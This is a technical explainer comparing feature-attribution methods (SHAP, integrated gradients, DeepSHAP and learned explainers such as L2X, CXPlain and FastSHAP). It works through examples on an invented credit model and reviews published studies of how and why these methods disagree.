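# Comparing SHAP, integrated gradients and learned explainers: how to run a fair test and what published tests have found

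## What SHAP, integrated gradients and learned explainers compute

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score that describes how it contributed to that prediction. The features might be an applicant's debts and years of employment in a credit model, pixels in an image classifier, or words in a text classifier. Developers use these scores to look for faults. For example, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found that a question classifier associated the name "charles" with yes/no questions.

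SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a prediction among the features using a rule from cooperative game theory. Integrated gradients adds up the model's derivatives along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. Learned explainers are neural networks trained on many inputs to produce an explanation in one forward pass. These methods mostly measure different quantities, even though they all output one number per feature, so a comparison has to begin with the definitions.

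### A prediction to divide

Consider an invented credit model with three inputs: missed payments in the past year ($m$), debt as a multiple of yearly income ($r$) and years in the current job ($t$). The model outputs a risk score:

$$f(m,r,t) = 10 + 3m^2r - 2t$$

An applicant with two missed payments, debts equal to one year's income and three years in the job scores $10 + 12 - 6 = 16$. To explain what raised or lowered this score, we compare it with the score of a reference input, which stands for "no information" and which many papers call the baseline. Here the reference input can be an applicant with zeros on all three features, who scores 10.

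An attribution then has to account for the 6-point difference between 10 and 16. Job tenure is easy to attribute because it has its own term, which subtracts 6 points. Missed payments and debt together add 12 points, but they add nothing if either feature is zero. The model's formula doesn't determine how to divide those 12 points between the two features. The division depends on a convention, and SHAP and integrated gradients use different ones.

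### Shapley values and the value function

Shapley values come from game theory, where they share out the winnings of a team among its players. To apply them to a model, one needs to know what the model would output if only some of the features were present. The rule that supplies this number for every subset $S$ of the features is the value function, $v(S)$. For $d$ features, with $N$ as the full set, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

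$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when we add feature $i$ to the subset $S$, and the formula takes a weighted average of that change over all subsets without $i$. Equivalently, we can add the features one at a time in every possible order and average the change in output when we add feature $i$.

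In the credit example, let $v(S)$ be the model's output with the features outside $S$ set to zero. Adding missed payments to $S$ raises the output by 12 points if debt is already in $S$, and by nothing otherwise. Debt comes before missed payments in half of the orders in which the features can be added, so missed payments get a score of 6. By the same reasoning, debt gets 6 and job tenure gets −6. The scores sum to 6, which equals the difference between the prediction and the output at the reference. This property is called completeness, or efficiency in the literature on Shapley values.

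Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the main argument for using Shapley values in machine learning. They considered explanations that are linear in the presence or absence of each feature, and required them to have three properties. Local accuracy is the same property as completeness. Missingness means that an absent feature gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every context, the feature's score does not fall. Only Shapley values satisfy all three. However, the theorem applies only once a way to represent absent features has been chosen, and it doesn't show which one to choose.

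The choice matters a good deal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three common value functions:

$$v_{\text{ref}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}) \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The single-reference version fills the absent features $\bar S$ from one fixed input $x'$, as in the calculation above. The marginal version fills them from many background inputs and averages the outputs. Suppose the background consists of the all-zero applicant and a second applicant with no missed payments, a debt ratio of 1 and three years in the job, who scores 4. For the same model and applicant as before, the Shapley values become 9 for missed payments, 3 for debt and −3 for tenure. They sum to 9, the difference between the applicant's score of 16 and the average background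 score of 7.

The conditional version averages only over inputs that agree with the known features. If every applicant in the lender's data with two missed payments also has a debt ratio of 1, then knowing the missed payments reveals the debt, and $v_{\text{cond}}$ for missed payments alone already includes the 12 points. The marginal version would combine two missed payments with zero debt, a combination that no applicant in the data has. However, the conditional version can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model's formula ignores, if that feature correlates with one that the formula uses. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes the contrast as dependence on the information a feature carries versus algebraic dependence on the feature itself. The two versions agree in general only if the features are independent.

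Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version. For their model-agnostic estimators, they assumed independent features, which turns the conditional expectation into the marginal one. They simplified further by assuming a linear model, which lets absent features be replaced by their means. So two papers can report different "SHAP values" for the same prediction, depending on which calculation they use.

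### How KernelSHAP estimates them

The exact formula needs the value function for all $2^d$ subsets. That is 8 subsets for the credit model and more than a billion for a model with 30 features. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, avoids the full sum by treating the Shapley values as the coefficients of a regression:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{S\sim p}\Big[\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

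$$p(S) \propto \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}, \qquad 0<|S|<d$$

The procedure draws subsets from $p$, evaluates the value function on each, and fits the coefficients by least squares, with the constraint enforcing completeness. The weights in $p$ make the solution equal to the Shapley values. They are largest for very small and very large subsets. With ten features, each one-feature subset has 70 times the weight of each five-feature subset. For the credit model, all six intermediate subsets have equal weight, and fitting them gives back 6, 6 and −6.

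When KernelSHAP samples only some of the subsets, it estimates the Shapley values, and the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it works equally for a neural network and a forest of decision trees. However, it requires many model runs. The marginal value function takes one run per background input for each subset, so 1,000 subsets and 100 background inputs require 100,000 runs, and the next applicant requires a new regression from the start.

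### Integrated gradients

If a model is differentiable, one can start with a method that takes less computation. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes, so one could score each feature by multiplying its value by its derivative. This fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=2$, but the curve is flat at $x=2$, so the gradient there is zero and the model's only feature gets no credit for the change.

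Integrated gradients avoids the problem by collecting derivatives along the whole straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness that follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

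With zeros as the reference, integrated gradients assigns 8 to the credit applicant's missed payments, 4 to debt and −6 to tenure. The total is 6, as with the Shapley values, but the Shapley values split the 12 joint points from missed payments and debt equally. Integrated gradients gives missed payments twice as much as debt because the formula squares missed payments, so their derivative contributes twice as much along the line from the reference to the applicant.

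Shapley values and integrated gradients take different routes from the reference to the input, which can be pictured as opposite corners of a box with one dimension per feature. Shapley values with a single reference average over all routes along the edges, switching one feature at a time from its reference value to its actual value. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal, changing all features together. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, a reference of zeros and the input $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$. Integrated gradients attributes the full change of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number everywhere on the diagonal after the reference, while Shapley values give each feature one half. They consider a preference for either result somewhat subjective, but raise the practical concern that the mixtures of input and reference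 used by Shapley values may look unlike anything in the training data. Points on the diagonal can also look unusual, such as a photograph dimmed to a tenth of its brightness.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values each have uniqueness theorems, but these start from different axioms, so citing one as evidence that the other method is wrong assumes the conclusion. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only integrated gradients treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply replacements. One of these shows that integrated gradients is the only method in a class of attribution methods that satisfies linearity, completeness, a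 zero score for unused features and a condition combining symmetry with monotonicity.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the sum within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference in outputs, so if they do not, the number of steps is too small. This check detects only integration errors, so it does not reveal a badly chosen reference.

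"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a reference input that carries no signal and on which the prediction is close to zero, such as a black image for an object classifier or an all-zero word embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word) for a text model. Because integrated gradients multiplies by $(x_i - x'_i)$, the difference between the input and the reference, a black pixel gets a score of exactly zero against a black reference, even if the classifier responds to that region being black.

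### Averaging over many references: expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed a way round the single reference. Their method, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over references $x'$ drawn from the data $D$:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

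Computing a full integral for each reference would take a lot of computation. Instead, each draw uses one random reference and one random point on the line between it and the input, which requires only one gradient evaluation. Averaging over the draws approximates both the integral and the average over references. Erion and colleagues used 100 draws for their image explanations. The scores sum, up to sampling error, to the prediction minus the average output over the references.

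Users of explanation software often know this method as GradientSHAP, but in general it does not converge to Shapley values. With the two background applicants from above, expected gradients gives 10, 2 and −3, whereas the Shapley values with the marginal value function were 9, 3 and −3. Both sets sum to 9. They differ because expected gradients follows the diagonal path, and more samples would not remove the difference.

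Erion and colleagues provide modest evidence that many references are better than one. On synthetic data with correlated features, they compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 scores that measure how the output changes as features are removed or kept. Expected gradients scored better on 17, but the margins were narrow, for example 3.73 against 3.67 on a score where random attributions got 0.03. The reported significance ($p = 7.2\times10^{-5}$) comes from counting wins as if the 18 scores were independent, although they are variations of one procedure on the same synthetic data.

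### DeepSHAP is not a learned explainer

The Python package shap, which accompanies Lundberg and Lee's work, includes a class named DeepExplainer that implements DeepSHAP, a method that requires no training. "Deep" refers to the model being explained, though newcomers sometimes take DeepExplainer for a deep network that produces explanations. The user must supply a set of background examples, which the method uses only as references, not as training data.

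DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares each network unit's activity on the actual input with its activity on a reference input. For each input to a component of the network, DeepSHAP computes a multiplier by dividing that input's Shapley value by its difference from its reference value. It then multiplies these backwards through the layers, as the chain rule does with derivatives.

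For the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is $(-1)/(-2) = 1/2$. The two subtractions each have a multiplier of −1, so the product of all three multipliers is 1/2. Multiplying this by the input difference of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output that the plain gradient missed.

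DeepSHAP is fast because it takes about one forward and one backward pass per reference. It is also approximate, because the Shapley value for a whole network is generally not the product of the Shapley ratios of its parts. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function but receive different DeepLIFT scores. The same problem should affect DeepSHAP, which composes its multipliers the same way. Integrated gradients depends only on the function, so it gives both networks the same scores.

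### Learned explainers and the masked-input surrogate

The methods described so far compute each explanation from scratch, which can be too slow for a busy system. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that SHAP takes around 27 seconds to explain one 32-by-32-pixel image. A learned explainer moves the computation to a training phase and then needs one pass per input, so it is also called an amortized explainer.

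Most of these explainers face a difficulty that KernelSHAP shares. Their training relies on predictions from partial inputs, and an ordinary model has never seen a partial input. Filling the gaps with zeros can produce inputs on which the model's behaviour means little. A masked-input surrogate is a second model, trained on randomly masked inputs to predict the original model's output, or the true label, from the features that remain. If $g$ denotes the surrogate and $x_S$ the input with everything outside $S$ masked, training on the original model's output minimises

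$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\big)\Big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the distance between two probability distributions. The best possible surrogate outputs $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S]$, which is the conditional value function. Each value then costs one pass of the surrogate in place of an average over background inputs. In exchange, the explanation now rests on a second model, and whatever the surrogate gets wrong ends up in the scores. A surrogate trained on labels has a different target altogether, because it estimates how the features relate to the label in the data, whatever the original model does with them.

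Learned explainers differ most in what they output. Some select features, some predict how much the model's error would rise without each feature, and some predict Shapley values.

**Feature selectors.** L2X, from Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, picks a fixed number $k$ of features for each input. The goal is to maximise the mutual information between the chosen features and the model's output, that is, the amount by which knowing those features reduces uncertainty about the output. Exact computation is out of reach, so Chen and colleagues train two networks together. A selector assigns a weight to each feature and chooses a subset $S$; a predictor $g$ tries to reproduce the original model's class probabilities $P_m$ from the selected features, with zeros in place of the rest:

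$$\max_{\text{selector},\,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim \text{selector}(x)}\Big[\sum_{y} P_m(y\mid x)\,\log g(y\mid x_S)\Big]$$

Choosing a subset is a discrete step with no usable gradient, so training uses a smooth random approximation instead. At explanation time the predictor is not used, and the $k$ features with the largest weights are the explanation. The predictor is effectively a masked-input surrogate, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, except that it trains on the selector's masks rather than random ones.

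INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) replaces the fixed $k$ with a penalty on the number of selected features, so the size of the subset can vary from input to input. It trains a selector and a predictor, along with a third network that stabilizes the selector's training. REAL-X (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, *Have We Learned to Explain?*, 2021) keeps the penalty but trains the predictor separately from the selector, because the two can use the choice of features as a code for the class when they are trained together. The predictor trains on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half.

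None of the selectors divides a prediction among the features. For the credit applicant, a selector might return missed payments and debt, but its output would not show that tenure lowered the score. Its weights need not sum to 6, so completeness does not apply. What the selection explains depends on the training target. L2X trains toward the model's outputs, so its selections explain the model. The REAL-X paper's notation allows the target to be either a trained model's output or the label, and if it is the label, the selections describe the data.

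**Predictors of the change in error.** CXPlain, from Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, starts from the true outcome $y$ and a loss function $\mathcal{L}$. It removes one feature at a time, usually by substituting zero or the feature's mean, and records how much the model's error rises:

$$\Delta\varepsilon_i = \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(x_{\setminus i})\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(x)\big), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\Delta\varepsilon_i}{\sum_j \Delta\varepsilon_j}$$

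An explainer network then learns to predict the shares $\omega_i$ from the input alone. Computing the target shares for $N$ training inputs with $p$ features takes $N(p+1)$ runs of the original model. The network is useful for new inputs whose outcome is unknown. Schwab and Karlen note that one can compute the shares directly when labels are available.

Suppose the credit applicant's actual outcome was 14, on the same scale as the score, and the loss is squared error. The model's error is 4. Removing either missed payments or debt lowers the prediction to 4 and raises the error by 96. Removing tenure raises the prediction to 22 and the error by 60. The shares are therefore 38% each for missed payments and debt, and 24% for tenure. Tenure gets a positive share even though it lowered the score, because the shares measure a feature's effect on accuracy, regardless of whether it raises or lowers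 the score. Missed payments and debt each get credit for all of their joint 12 points, because removing either one eliminates the whole term. If the actual outcome were 20, removing tenure would improve the prediction, and the formula as written would give tenure a negative share. CXPlain scores and Shapley values are therefore hard to compare except by rank, and even the ranks can differ for good reasons.

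**Predictors of Shapley values.** FastSHAP estimates a Shapley value for every feature and, for a classifier, for every class. It is the only learned explainer covered here that estimates the same quantities as KernelSHAP. It trains on KernelSHAP's least-squares objective across many inputs at once, so it needs no precomputed Shapley values. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the optimal solution to that objective outputs exact Shapley values. In practice, the network's scores don't sum exactly to the change in output, so a correction step spreads the difference equally over the features to restore completeness. FastSHAP works with any value function. By default it uses the conditional one, estimated with a masked-input surrogate, so comparing its scores with KernelSHAP's makes sense only if KernelSHAP uses the same surrogate.

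Because the methods are defined differently, they have different practical requirements. In the table, "model" means the original model, and the training column covers the explainer and any network trained along with it.

| Method | Gradients of the model | Model queries | Reference input | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | No | Many per explanation: one per sampled subset, times the number of background inputs | One or many; none with a surrogate | None, unless it uses a surrogate |
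| Integrated gradients | Yes | Usually 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per explanation | One | None |
| Expected gradients (GradientSHAP) | Yes | One gradient evaluation per draw | Many, drawn from the data | None |
| DeepSHAP | Needs access to the network's layers | About one forward and one backward pass per reference | One or many | None |
| L2X | No | Outputs on the training inputs; none afterwards | None, but needs a fill value for masked features | Unlabelled inputs with the model's outputs |
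| INVASE, REAL-X | No | Outputs on the training inputs if the target is the model; none afterwards | None, but need a fill value | Inputs with labels or with the model's outputs |
| CXPlain | No | $N(p+1)$ before training; none afterwards | None, but needs a fill value such as zero or the mean | Labelled inputs |
| FastSHAP | No | Many during training, of the model or its surrogate; at most a few afterwards, for the completeness correction | None with a surrogate; otherwise one or many | Unlabelled inputs, used for the surrogate as well |

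## Giving every method the same model, output and reference input

A fair comparison changes only the explanation method. The trained model, the output being explained, the reference input, the units treated as features, and any later processing of the scores should all stay the same. If one of these changes along with the method, the scores can differ even when the methods would agree under the same settings.

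### The reference can matter more than the method

The function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2x_2$ equals 1 at the input $(1,1)$. It has the same form as the joint term for missed payments and debt in the credit model.

With $(0,0)$ as the reference, either feature alone leaves the output at 0. Whichever feature we add second therefore gets the full change of 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. Integrated gradients follows the line of points $(\alpha,\alpha)$:

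$$\text{IG}_1=\int_0^1 2\alpha\cdot\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac{2}{3},\qquad \text{IG}_2=\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

Both pairs of scores sum to 1, so both are complete, and neither contains a mistake.

If the reference is instead $(0,1)$, the second feature already has its actual value, so it cannot account for any of the change, and both methods give $(1,0)$. If the reference is $(1,0)$, both give $(0,1)$.

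| Reference | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | $(1/2,\ 1/2)$ | $(2/3,\ 1/3)$ |
| $(0,1)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ |
| $(1,0)$ | $(0,\ 1)$ | $(0,\ 1)$ |

With $(0,0)$ as the reference, changing the method moves 1/6 of a point from one feature to the other. Changing the reference from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$ moves the whole point. A study that used one of these last two references for Shapley values and the other for integrated gradients would report total disagreement, although the methods agree exactly when both use $(0,1)$ or both use $(1,0)$.

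### When Shapley values and integrated gradients coincide

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, worked out when baseline Shapley (Shapley values with a single reference input) and integrated gradients agree for common statistical models. The two methods give the same attributions for additive models, in which each feature has its own differentiable term, even if those terms are nonlinear. They also agree for plain products such as $x_1x_2x_3$, and therefore for regression models that add such products to separate terms for each feature.

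They diverge for more complicated interactions. For the term $\beta x_1x_2^2$, subtracting one of Feng and colleagues' formulas from the other gives

$$\phi_1^{\text{Shapley}}-\phi_1^{\text{IG}}=\frac{\beta}{6}\,(x_1-x_1')(x_2-x_2')^2$$

with an equal and opposite difference for $x_2$. In the credit model, debt plays the part of $x_1$ and missed payments the part of $x_2$, so the difference is $3\cdot1\cdot2^2/6=2$. This is the gap between debt's Shapley value of 6 and its integrated-gradients score of 4. The formula also shows that the gap vanishes if either feature equals its reference value, and that it grows quickly as the input moves away from the reference.

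Integrated gradients and Shapley values also differ on the function $\max(x_1,x_2)$, which matters because the ReLU units in neural networks compute a maximum. At the input $(1,3)$ with a reference of zeros, integrated gradients gives all 3 points to $x_2$, while the Shapley values are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 2.5 for $x_2$.

Feng and colleagues then trained ReLU networks on 10,000 noisy samples from an additive function of five features and explained 100 random inputs, using the midpoint of the feature ranges as the reference. The methods agree for the true function, so any difference must come from the network's imperfect fit. Feng and colleagues did not consider these differences substantial. Their second function had eight features and included the terms $x_1x_2$, $0.5x_3x_4^2$, a maximum and an absolute value. The methods already differ on most features for this true function, and fitting a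 network did not make the differences much larger.

They conclude that the choice between the methods is a matter of convenience, and they recommend baseline Shapley because it also works for tree models, which have no usable gradients. However, their evidence that the differences are small is limited. They present the differences only as histograms, and the midpoint reference helps keep the differences small. Every feature ranges from −1 to 2, so no value is more than 1.5 from the reference. By the formula above, the term $0.5x_3x_4^2$ can produce a gap of at most 0.28. With a reference at the corner where all features equal −1, the gap could reach 2.25.

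If the methods differ on a model, one can choose between them by their properties, though lacking one of these properties does not make a method's scores wrong. Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, the scores are proportional to the feature values. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(1,3)$, it gives 16 and 48, whereas the Shapley values are 19 and 45. Feng and colleagues consider proportionality desirable in computer vision. Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its score.

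### The same trained model and the same output

Two models can make the same predictions while relying on different features. Suppose two features always have equal values in the data. The models $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$ then give identical predictions on every real input. At $(1,1)$, with a reference of zeros, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give these models attributions of $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$, respectively. If a researcher retrains the model between methods, the new copy may rely on the other feature, and the change in scores would look like an effect of the method. Researchers can avoid this by saving one set of weights and using every method to explain that model.

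A similar problem arises when methods can't all run on the same type of model. A benchmark that reports KernelSHAP for a random forest and integrated gradients for a neural network compares two models as well as two methods. So does one that uses FastSHAP to explain a masked-input surrogate and integrated gradients to explain the original model.

The methods must also explain the same output. A classifier computes an unbounded score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs, with both logits starting at 0. Fur adds 2 to both logits, and slit pupils add 1 to the cat logit only. An explanation of the cat logit gives fur 2 and slit pupils 1. An explanation of the cat probability gives fur 0, because fur raises both logits equally, and slit pupils 0.23, because they raise the probability from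 0.50 to 0.73. Shapley values and integrated gradients both give these answers, so a study that used logits for one method and probabilities for the other would find that they rank the features in opposite orders, even though they agree on each output.

The explained class has an even stronger effect. With two classes, the probabilities sum to 1, so every feature's score for "refuse" is the negative of its score for "approve". The same method applied to opposite classes would therefore produce scores with a correlation of −1. The choice between the predicted class and the true class matters for the same reason whenever the model misclassifies an input. CXPlain cannot explain the same output as the other methods, because it explains the model's error.

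### Pixels, superpixels and words

Researchers usually run KernelSHAP on images using superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that the method switches on and off together. Integrated gradients produces a score for every pixel. Adding up the pixel scores in each patch may not put the two methods on the same scale, because the result can still depend on the units.

For the function $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a reference of zeros, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature 1/3, as Feng and colleagues' result for products requires. If the first two features are grouped into one patch, adding their integrated-gradients scores gives the patch 2/3 and leaves 1/3 for the third feature. Shapley values that treat the patch as a single feature give 1/2 to each side, since neither side produces any output without the other. With the patch as one variable, the function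 becomes $x_1^2x_2$, as in the first example. So grouping pixels can create a difference between methods that agree on individual pixels. A comparison should use the same units for every method, and if the conclusion depends on the units, it should report results for more than one set.

For text, integrated gradients gives a score to every number in a word's embedding. Adding these scores gives the word's contribution and preserves completeness. Some analyses instead treat the scores as a vector and take its length. If a word has two scores of 3 and −3, their sum is 0 but the vector's length is about 4.2, so the word can look unimportant under one convention and important under the other. Splitting a word into several tokens also spreads its score over several entries, which affects any count of the "top ten features".

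### Signs and normalisation

For the credit applicant, integrated gradients gave 8 to missed payments, 4 to debt and −6 to tenure. Tenure ranks last by signed value but second by absolute value. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, is only 0.5 between these two orderings. A comparison that ranks one method's scores by signed value and another's by absolute value can therefore show considerable disagreement even when both methods give identical scores.

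Researchers often take absolute values to show how strongly each feature matters, but this removes the distinction between evidence for and against the prediction. It also breaks completeness. The credit scores sum to 6, but their absolute values sum to 18. Normalising by dividing all scores for an input by the largest one keeps their order, but it makes a prediction that barely differs from the reference look the same as one that differs greatly. This matters when researchers average scores over many inputs to rank features for a whole dataset. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces misinterpretations of attributions partly to such visualisation choices and partly to the choice of reference. The safest approach is to store the raw signed scores and apply the same processing to every method afterwards.

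### How much disagreement do unmatched settings explain?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) published the best-known measurements of disagreement in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often found that methods gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought that the numerical values from different methods could not be compared directly.

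Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Besides rank correlation, they include feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement, which also requires those features to have the same rank. They compared six methods: KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the predictions around the input). The tabular datasets were COMPAS, which has seven features describing criminal defendants, and German Credit, which has twenty describing loan applicants. The researchers also explained a classifier of news texts and the image classifier ResNet-18.

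The results varied widely:

- For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple inputs.
- For news texts, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- On images, KernelSHAP and LIME had a rank correlation of 0.90 over superpixels, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 over pixels.

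Sarpong and Commey say the 2022 study found a median rank correlation below 0.5, but the paper gives no such figure. A single median would also hide the large differences between pairs.

Too little computation is an unlikely cause on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues evaluated all 128 subsets of its seven features, which gives exact Shapley values for the chosen value function, and used 1,500 steps for integrated gradients. Sampling error may matter more for the news texts, where they ran KernelSHAP with 500 samples on sentences averaging about 44 words. Their convergence check compared each explanation with the one from the previous sample size, so it could not measure how far the estimates were from exact Shapley values.

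Some of the disagreement follows from the definitions. On COMPAS, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure how steeply the output changes around the input. The other two methods also account for the feature's size. For $3x_1+x_2$ at $(1,10)$, the slopes are 3 and 1, while the contributions relative to zero are 3 and 10. The rankings are opposite, and no choice of settings would make them agree, because they rank different quantities.

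The disagreement between KernelSHAP and integrated gradients is harder to interpret because Krishna and colleagues do not state the reference for integrated gradients, the background data for KernelSHAP, or whether the methods explained logits or probabilities. Their logistic regressions could have served as a check. The logit of a logistic regression is a weighted sum, so with a shared reference both methods give exactly $w_i(x_i-x_i')$ for a feature with weight $w_i$. Any difference between them on the logit would have to come from unmatched settings.

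Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on whether the features are pixels or superpixels, but their image results are weak evidence for this because the methods changed along with the units. KernelSHAP and LIME both fit linear models to predictions on masked images, so they are likely to agree with each other more than integrated gradients and SmoothGrad do. High feature agreement on COMPAS also needs a correction for chance, because two random sets of five features out of seven overlap by 71% on average and always by at least 60%.

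The study thus shows that the explanations practitioners see often conflict, but not how much conflict would remain with matched settings. Estimating that would require running KernelSHAP and integrated gradients on the same models, both with and without a common reference and output. Until someone does this, the disagreement between these two methods could be mostly genuine or mostly a result of the settings.

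In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations. When KernelSHAP was one of the options, participants picked it in 66.7% of disagreements, often because they thought it suited tabular data or because they knew it well. The paper also reports that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary heuristics or expressed uncertainty, but that figure comes from the 14 participants who described their daily work, so it represents about 12 people. The journal version, Krishna et al. (2024), also concludes that practitioners often resolve disagreements with ad hoc heuristics.

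### Five choices and a ten-item checklist

Sarpong and Commey describe attribution methods by five choices, not all of which apply to every method: the value function, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the perturbation distribution, and the conservation rule. The perturbation distribution determines the altered inputs that a method such as LIME uses. The conservation rule determines how a method such as DeepLIFT passes contributions back through a network.

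From this they conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, reference, path and perturbation distribution. Read strictly, this seems too strong, because Shapley values and integrated gradients use different paths by definition, yet comparing them can still reveal something about the model. If both are computed exactly with the same reference and still differ, Feng and colleagues' results imply that the model must contain an interaction more complicated than a sum of plain products.

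Their procedure for investigating a disagreement is more useful. The first step is to check that both methods explain the same output with the same feature units. The next steps are to compare the methods' value functions and references, and to measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. If these steps reveal no discrepancy, one can report a substantive disagreement between the methods.

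Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The right-hand column below applies each item to comparisons of SHAP, integrated gradients and learned explainers.

| Item | What to report | In a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, its training and the output explained | One set of weights; the same class; logits or probabilities throughout |
| R2 | Feature units, grouping and display processing | The same pixels, patches or words; the same treatment of signs |
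| R3 | Reference input or distribution | The same point or background sample wherever a method uses one |
| R4 | Value function or perturbation distribution | The same surrogate for FastSHAP and KernelSHAP |
| R5 | Path, subset strategy or sampling design | Integration steps and sampled subsets |
| R6 | Mathematical properties satisfied and not satisfied | Whether the scores should sum to the change in output |
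| R7 | Approximation budget, random seeds and uncertainty | Variation over repeated runs |
| R8 | Whether scores change after randomising the model's weights or training labels | The same check for every method |
| R9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability | The same measures and test inputs |
| R10 | Known failure modes in this setting | For example, correlated features with the marginal value function |

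The authors offer the checklist as a proposal, not an established standard, and give two filled-in examples. One explains a tree-based credit model's probability using 1,000 reference samples. The other explains an image classifier's logit using integrated gradients and a blurred reference image. Each description is clear, but the details show that the resulting scores can't be compared directly. For learned explainers, the checklist needs a separate item for how the explainer and its surrogate were trained, because their training data, targets and tuning can change the explanation.

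### Choosing the reference input

The checklist requires a study to report its reference but doesn't specify which one to use. Sarpong and Commey think a reference of zeros, such as the black image that Sundararajan and colleagues suggested, is almost always wrong for images. They prefer a blurred or average image. Earlier experiments have not settled which reference is best. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which Arras and colleagues got better results from average images than from zeros. It also reviews one in which Sturmfels and colleagues tested zeros, noise, blurred images and maximally distant images and did not find one that was best.

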